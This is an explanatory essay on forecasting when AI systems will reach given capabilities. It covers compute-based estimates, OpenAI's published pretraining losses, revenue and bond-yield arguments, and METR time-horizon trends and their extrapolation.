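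In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. AI able to do the first 20% of those tasks, measured by economic value, would need about 10,000 times fewer. In his model, AI takes over more and more of the research that improves chips and software between those two points, so growth speeds up. The transition would take 4.4 years if growth stayed at 8.1 times a year, but Davidson's median is about three years. Both requirements are judgements, and because of this feedback, the second half of the transition depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers.

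*The Direct Approach* (Barnett and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2023) derives the requirement from measurements of language models. It estimates how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If each token gives the judge 0.001 units of evidence on average, measured in natural logarithms, and she wants odds of 100 to 1, she must read ln 100 / 0.001, or about 4,600 tokens. A model that can pass for a person over that length should be able to do any task that takes a person fewer tokens.

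For a model's text to pass as human for ten times as long, each token must contain, on average, a tenth as much evidence that a model wrote it. Under the scaling laws that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, that takes about three million times more training compute, or seven years of growth at the rate used here. This estimate is an upper bound, because a model can write a working program without writing it the way a person would. It also leaves out any training after the model has learned to predict text, and evidence from 2026 suggests that this omission is serious.

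### OpenAI's pretraining record

The Direct Approach depends on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model given the first three words assigns "chocolate" a probability of 40%, its error on that word is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over a large amount of text that is new to the model.

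Companies rarely publish loss figures. OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026 in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, because he wants developers to use loss as a shared basis for safety limits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

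*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws suggest the opposite should happen, since each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers loss by less than the one before. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take OpenAI about five months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

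How long the new rate will last depends on its cause. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. A LessWrong user suggests instead, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had available. If so, the fast decline is mostly catching up and will slow when the backlog is gone. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this yet, partly because, as Raschka complains, the company published the losses without the training compute. Without that figure, a forecaster can't tell how much of the decline came from better software and how much from bigger runs.

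The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects this because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and newer models train on more code. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, but he notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

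Broader measures of ability have so far not shown the same acceleration as loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit, but that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill raises benchmark scores without changing loss, and the share of OpenAI's progress that came from it rather than from lower loss has varied over the years. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

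Before 2026, the mismatch went the other way. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more useful. OpenAI made most of that progress in later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who relied on pretraining alone would have seen almost none of it. The clearest example is in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), where GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

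Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much loss leaves out. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted

ECI = constant − b × loss + 6.9 × years.

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Its last term implies that scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (the plausible range is 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which weakens Ord's worry, at least for open models.

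On Ivanov's figures, a capacity that needed 20 more points on the index would arrive in 1.5 years on the open-weight trend, or in 2.9 years if governments or companies kept loss from falling below today's level. He doubts that the figures would carry over unchanged to the leading closed models, particularly under such a limit, which would push every developer to work harder on the half of progress that doesn't come from lower loss.

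### Whether the growth can continue

In the worked forecast, spending doubles every year regardless of the returns. In *GATE*, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment depends on its expected returns. Investment buys compute, compute and research raise effective compute, and effective compute determines what share of the tasks in the economy AI can do. The resulting growth in output determines how much more investment is worthwhile.

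Suppose investors are considering a $200 billion data centre that will earn $600 billion if AI can automate a certain kind of work, and nothing otherwise. If they think success is 40% likely, the expected earnings are $240 billion and they build it. If one disappointing model lowers their estimate to 30%, the expected earnings fall to $180 billion and they don't. Modest news can therefore make spending stop or jump suddenly. GATE's recommended investment tends to be far higher than what companies actually spend, because its simulated investors foresee the gains from automation, while real investors are unsure of them. The model is more useful for working out how its parts affect one another than for predicting a date.

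Epoch AI examined several limits on this growth and expects it to last until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. This matches the low end of its growth range, since quadrupling every year for five years gives a 1,024-fold increase.

**Money.** Revenue at the leading AI companies was tripling every year. If that continued, it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify data centres on this scale. Forecasters can also use revenue itself as an anchor. Epoch AI counts a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and a fall in borrowing could be a sign of one. In December 2026, a Techkoll headline reported that analysts expected the large technology companies to issue fewer bonds in 2027. The companies might be planning to build less, or they might be able to fund more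 of the building from profits, so a forecaster should check their planned capital spending before lowering her growth rate.

The largest training runs of 2030 would need gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city. Frontier AI's power demand is growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year, more slowly than compute, partly because newer chips use less energy per calculation. Companies can split a run between several sites so that no single grid has to supply all of the power.

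**Data.** Training datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, and good text written by people may run out. Epoch AI thinks developers can make up the shortfall with images, video and model-generated text. Reasoning training already turns computing power into new data by having a model attempt many problems and learn from its successes.

**Chips.** The world's total stock of AI computing power grows about 2.3 times a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times. Training runs can outpace the stock for now because one run uses only about 2.5% of it. If both trends continued, a single run would need a quarter of the world's AI chips after about three and a half years, and all of them after five and a half. Before then, growth in training compute will have to slow to the growth rate of the chip stock. If software efficiency triples each year,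 that slowdown would lengthen the wait for a 1,000-fold increase in compute and software efficiency combined from 2.7 years to 3.6.

None of these limits stops growth entirely before 2030. A forecaster can account for them by assigning some probability to growth slowing in 2028 or 2029, instead of assuming a constant rate.

### Erdil's objection to extrapolation

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do to some degree and fails for tasks it can't do at all. He cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits the abilities that seemed important in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Anyone extrapolating from it would have predicted better versions of the systems of 2016.

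Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work that language models could affect, and assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable and would cut costs on that part by 15%. This gives a productivity gain of about 17.6% on 4.6% of tasks, or roughly 0.8% overall. Erdil considers that estimate reasonable for slightly better language models, but he expects AI in ten years to do many things that current models can't.

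In 2025, Epoch AI named proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement. About a year later, OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A forecaster in 2025 could not have predicted this by extrapolating scores, because there was no trend to extrapolate.

For tasks of this kind, Erdil starts from the human brain, as Cotra did. The brain shows that 10¹⁵ operations per second and 10²⁴ operations of learning are enough, given a good enough learning algorithm. Developers already have that much compute but lack the algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations of search. AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and Erdil expects that to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, 1,000-fold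 growth from 10³⁰ would cover three of them, a 20% chance. He halves this because the model may be wrong, and gets at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute.

This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal chances. If developers had used only 10²⁶, the same reasoning would give 3/19, or 16%. If the upper limit were 10³⁶, it would give 50%. Erdil's method can keep a forecaster from giving a new ability almost no chance merely because nobody has seen it yet, but she can't use it to determine whether to expect the ability in 2028 or 2038.

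Epoch AI partly agrees with him. It treats extrapolation as a minimum estimate of what AI will be able to do. It says that compute trends can't predict when AI will match a skilled person at every cognitive task, because nobody knows how much more scaling that would take or whether scaling would be enough.

### From general compute to one capacity

Persistence falls between Erdil's two kinds of task. Agents can already stay on an objective for a while, so their persistence can be measured, but nobody has shown how it relates to compute. The relationship may be weak, since clearer prompts and training to remember instructions have both helped agents stay on task without a larger pretraining run.

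General progress can also speed up while progress in one ability does not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, which was based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. On that benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and may not use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work, which may explain the difference. Progress on week-long tasks with few chances to start again could likewise be slower than average, or faster if developers train models for them directly.

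Ivanov's formula connects loss to a general index, and the trend in effective compute can be checked against loss. To forecast whether an agent can stay on task for seven days, a forecaster also needs to connect compute or the index to the result of that test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk writer quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked after OpenAI's post that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

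She could work out the connection herself by running the same persistence test on several models whose effective compute she can estimate. In an invented example, the success rates for week-long runs are 10% for the smallest model, 25% for one with ten times the effective compute, and 50% for one with 100 times. The odds of success are then 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1, so each tenfold increase triples them. Reaching the 80% pass mark, or odds of 4 to 1, would take ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 further factors of ten, or 18 times the largest model's effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of 8.1 a year, that would take 1.4 years.

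Three models are too few for a reliable estimate. If each tenfold increase in effective compute only doubled the odds, the model would need 100 times more of it, and the wait would be 2.2 years. Before using the formula, she should therefore fit it to the older models only and check whether it predicts the newest one. The models should also come from more than one company, and some should have had much more reinforcement learning than others for the same pretraining. If two models with equal compute get very different results, as GPT-4o and o3 did on general ability, she needs to add the training after pretraining as a separate input or stop using compute to forecast when this capacity will appear.

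## Forecasting from revenue and asset prices

Forecasts based on compute depend on a guess about how much compute a capacity needs. Revenue and asset prices give forecasters a separate check. Revenue measures how much customers pay for what AI does now, while share and bond prices reflect what investors expect it to do later.

Revenue has one clear advantage over test scores. Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but a customer who renews her subscription has probably found the model useful in her own work. Still, people pay for many things besides capability, and a developer could earn a lot of money from models that do five-minute jobs, so high revenue doesn't show that a model can do longer ones.

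### The revenue anchor

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses revenue to forecast a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

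The new method starts with a curve that relates the leading model developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

revenue = today's revenue × 10^(points gained / 15).

The forecast starts with a guess at how much the leading developer would be earning when it had just built the Automated Coder. The curve shows which index score corresponds to that revenue, and a model of compute and software progress is then used to estimate when AI will reach that score. Because the curve relates revenue to the index score rather than to the date, the forecast date changes if data-centre construction slows down or AI speeds up research.

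In August 2026 they put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. On the fitted curve, revenue would therefore grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. They expect a slowdown soon and assume growth of 5 to 7 times a year instead. Some slowdown is hard to avoid, because at tenfold growth a company with annual revenue of $65 billion would pass the world's current annual output in a little over three years.

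As an illustration, suppose the leading developer's annual revenue is $65 billion in September 2026 and the Automated Coder arrives when that revenue reaches $1 trillion. Revenue must then grow 15.4-fold. If it grows sixfold each year, this takes ln 15.4 / ln 6 = 1.5 years, until around March 2028. If it doubles each year, this takes 3.9 years, until about August 2030.

| Threshold revenue | Years at twofold growth | Years at 4.7-fold growth | Years at sixfold growth |
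|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| $1 trillion | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| $3 trillion | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The middle column uses Anthropic's latest growth rate. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year (1.47⁴), slightly below the authors' range. But revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter, equivalent to 35-fold a year, and third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. The trillion-dollar threshold is nine to 21 months away, depending on which of these rates the forecaster uses.

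### What else moves revenue

The authors have doubts about the method. It leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as changes in the share of computing power that serves customers and in the profit margin on serving them. Even if those stayed the same, revenue might not grow exponentially. The authors account for both problems only by intuition, when they choose their inputs. They give more weight to coding uplift, the speed-up AI gives programmers, partly because it is clearer how much uplift corresponds to the Automated Coder.

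Computing power alone can change revenue a great deal. If a developer doubles its computing power, raises the share that serves customers from 40% to 60%, and sells all the extra capacity at the same price, its revenue triples without any change in the model. On the fitted curve, a tripling looks like a gain of 7 points, or almost six months of progress.

Falling prices can instead hide progress. A developer that halves its price must sell twice as much work to earn the same revenue, so a better and cheaper model may bring in no extra money. Margins also matter because a company can't keep growing at a loss forever. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

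Companies may also spend months on trials before they buy a model for all their staff, so revenue can keep rising long after the model's abilities have stopped improving. The leading developer can raise its revenue by winning customers from its rivals, but that increase is weak evidence about AI as a whole.

All three of the AI Futures Project's methods (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue) gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three share one model of compute and software progress and the same people chose their inputs. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

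### The interest-rate argument

Revenue measures current sales, whereas today's price of a 30-year bond depends on beliefs about the next 30 years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using such prices to forecast transformative AI. Its argument, which concerns real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), has five premises.

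1. Transformative AI would either make the economy grow extremely fast or create a serious risk of human extinction.
2. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead.
3. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract money, so real interest rates rise.
4. Bond prices reflect well-informed beliefs about the future.
5. Long-term real interest rates are not especially high.

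In their original 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong about it. Anyone who accepts the first three premises and expects transformative AI soon has to conclude that markets are wrong, and could in principle make money by betting against them.

Economists often write the link between growth and interest rates as

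real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of catastrophe − allowance for uncertainty,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would add 56 percentage points to the interest rate. Halperin uses 30% as a rough benchmark in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He considers interest rates a cleaner signal than share prices, because the risk of extinction lowers share prices while faster growth might raise them.

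The first premise limits what we can conclude from the argument. Halperin thinks AI companies could keep increasing their revenue very quickly for years without the economy growing by anything like 30%. He also says it would be hard to use interest rates to detect an expected rise in growth from 2% or 3% to 5%. AI could therefore become dangerous, or very profitable, without being transformative in his sense.

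People might also save more, not less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought expensive new medical treatments, for example, people might save to afford them. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs would have reason to save even if the average person was about to get richer.

Uncertainty weakens the second premise, because people who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor want safe savings. In the model in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If the model is right, a forecaster could see almost normal interest rates just before an enormous boom.

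### How much a small probability should matter

Long-term rates also rise little when transformative AI is possible but unlikely. Let q be the chance that, by the time a bond pays out, its buyer will be dead or so rich that the money means nothing to her. She will pay only (1 − q) times as much for the bond as she otherwise would, which raises its annual yield by about −ln(1 − q) divided by the number of years to payout.

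| Chance that the money is worthless by payout | Added to 10-year yield, in percentage points | Added to 30-year yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

Real yields of about 3% are hard to reconcile with investors thinking that transformative AI is more likely than not within ten years. Investors could still give it a 10% chance, because ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide a one-percentage-point rise in yields. Interest rates are therefore little help in distinguishing a 1% chance from a 10% chance, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for unlikely but terrible outcomes.

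### What happens to bonds when companies release models

If the theory is right, real yields should rise around the release of a new model that convinces investors transformative AI is closer. The 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

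The researchers then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. In a simple version of the theory, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either effect would be a surprising response to good news about AI progress.

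Chance is one possible explanation. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that movements this large within 15 trading days of a release would occur 4% of the time if releases had no effect. A second test with different assumptions gives 8%. Over 30 trading days, the figures are 13% and 15%. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors do expect faster growth. For instance, AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or a richer economy might make government debt safer. Either would raise demand for government bonds and lower their yields.

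*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit from the technology, since open and closed models use similar technology, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

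Longer-term changes in interest rates don't fit the theory any better. Many estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Although economists often attribute part of this rise to AI, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found in _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_ that the four estimates they used fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

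Chow and colleagues have better evidence for the general link between growth and interest rates. They compared countries and found higher real rates where people expected faster growth. This supports the mechanism but doesn't establish that it dominates when the growth comes from AI. The release studies leave even the direction of the effect in doubt, so forecasters have good reason not to treat every movement in yields as a change in AI timelines.

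### Interest rates in 2026

Real rates rose sharply after the period these studies cover. The 30-year US real rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, which Halperin called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. By August it was around 3%, according to Robertson's (2026) Reuters analysis, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, 1.06 points higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*.

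If AI beliefs explained that entire increase, investors might have raised their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome within ten years from zero to about 10%. Several other causes could explain the increase. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Baker (2026), in *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High*, adds the cost of the war with Iran and the unpredictability of US policy. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, favours the simpler explanation that traders have become more confident about growth.

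Inflation probably explains less of the rise in Treasury yields. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) linked September's jump to renewed fear of inflation, but *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026), published the same day, showed that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real yields.

In Chow and colleagues' argument, interest rates rise because ordinary people save less, but in 2026 they rose at least partly because AI companies were borrowing to build data centres. A forecaster who has already used that investment to project computing power would count it twice if she also treated the resulting rise in rates as evidence of faster progress.

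### Share prices as forecasts

Share prices are even harder to convert into forecast dates. A company's shares can rise because investors expect AI to improve, because they expect this company to beat its rivals, or because interest rates have fallen. Faster economic growth could also raise interest rates enough to make distant profits worth less today.

Wachter and Wachter avoid part of this problem by starting from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. In the economists' model, companies invest until one more dollar just breaks even, so spending on this scale makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level. They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which gives a 25% chance of two more jumps and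 a 25% chance of none. The resulting scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030.

They use share prices only for the period after 2030, and infer that investors see about a 4% chance of another such jump each year. The calculation shows what the companies' spending would imply if their managers were right, but it can't show that they are. The 50% figure is an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty.

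Share prices also changed direction quickly in 2026. Robertson described shares at record highs in August. By the end of November, AI shares had sold off heavily, and 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reported growing worries that investment would slow. The Nasdaq then regained 5% in the week to 3 December. A global index of inflation-linked bonds fell by 1.9% in November, which suggests that real yields were rising while AI shares were falling. As forecasts of AI progress, these movements conflict, because rising real yields would imply faster progress and falling AI shares would imply slower progress.

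### What prices can show about persistent goals

An agent that can stay on task for a week could exist long before the economy grows by 30% a year, so ordinary interest rates are no reason to expect such an agent to arrive late. Total AI revenue is only slightly more informative. Sales of long, unattended work by AI agents are much better evidence, because customers have little reason to keep buying week-long runs from an agent that loses track of its objective partway through.

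An invented example shows the difference. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some existing agent could stay on task for seven days in at least 80% of runs. She then learns that customers spend $1 billion a year on week-long unattended jobs and pay only for finished work. She judges that she would see such a market 60% of the time if the agent existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. Her estimate rises to

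(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%.

If she had learned only that the leading developer's total revenue had doubled, she might have put those chances at 90% and 70%. Her estimate would have risen from 20% to just 24%.

She would have to check that the work was unattended. A seller could divide a week-long job into hundreds of short ones and restate the objective each time, or employ people to correct the agent when it strayed. Contract terms can help. For example, an insurer that charged $100 to cover $1,000 of damage from a failed run would presumably expect fewer than one run in ten to fail in that way.

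The absence of such a market would be weaker evidence, because a developer might use its best agents only for its own research, and customers might prefer regular checks even if the agent didn't need them. Hardly anyone wants to buy an agent that resists changes to its aims, so sales are almost no evidence either way about that capacity.

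## Extrapolating measured performance

A forecaster can also extrapolate from test results. In 2026, most forecasts of this kind use METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or coding uplift. None of these was designed to measure persistence, so the forecaster still has to work out what an upward trend implies about it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new hires or freelancers, because they know little about a project when they start. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. For some tasks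 METR has no reliable timings, so it uses an expert's estimate.

An AI agent then tries each task six times. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, so a full test takes about 1,000 runs, which METR screens for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve, which can be written

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

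GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. The curve would also put the 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

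A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over quite different tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again on a failed task would help only in the mixed group.

METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The work must also form one coherent task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

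### Why the best models are hard to measure

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimates imply a doubling time of less than two months, but the intervals overlap so much that the estimates are weak evidence of the pace. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

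Because the best models now complete most of the suite, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a small number of very long tasks. Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess how long those tasks take a person. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could already move the estimate.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor,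 so are all the horizons, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the trend would be wrong too.

Doubling a task's length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. It found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in horizons while models were in the 2-to-30-minute range may reflect this uneven rise in difficulty.

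### Extending the line

The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's original paper found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) revised its estimate from 109 days to 89 when it moved to a larger suite with more long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, eightfold if every four months and 17-fold if every 89 days.

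To forecast when the horizon will reach some target, a forecaster calculates

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon).

The table applies this to a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and counts the months from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The columns use the middle and the two ends of that model's interval.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
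|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 27 months | 9 months |

Uncertainty about the trend line's current level matters about as much as uncertainty about its slope. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% raises the target roughly fivefold, which adds 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the middle growth rate.

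Whether the recent pace will last depends on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the pace to the growth of reinforcement learning and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's computing power, the developer can increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses half, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

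### Exponential or faster

If AI systems one day outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon by this definition will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the curve would have to bend upwards. Another argument for an upward bend is that going from month-long tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. An argument against it is that developers have far fewer examples of year-long projects to train on than of hour-long ones, and must wait much longer to find out whether an attempt worked.

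The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* relied heavily on such a bend. Its timelines model gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Critics objected that the curve produces an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach ten years of human work (20,000 hours) from the model's actual starting point and from an absurd one.

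| Starting horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would be eight months behind. Critics also pointed out that the original model treated both the starting horizon and the 10% figure as exactly known. The forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30 months.

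Past data can't settle which curve is right. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But the curves in the table hardly differ at first. The first three doublings take 13.5 months on one and 12.2 on the other, a smaller gap than the noise in a single measurement. A reply in tdo's thread noted that *AI 2027*'s faster curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times what GPT-5 had managed that August. This counts against that curve with those settings, but a curve that bends more gently or later would still be consistent with the result.

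The choice of curve therefore matters little for a forecast of the next year but may determine a forecast of the next ten years. A forecaster who wants a date for month-long tasks can use the exponential and widen her range. If she wants a date for tasks that take ten years, her forecast will depend mostly on her opinion about r.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

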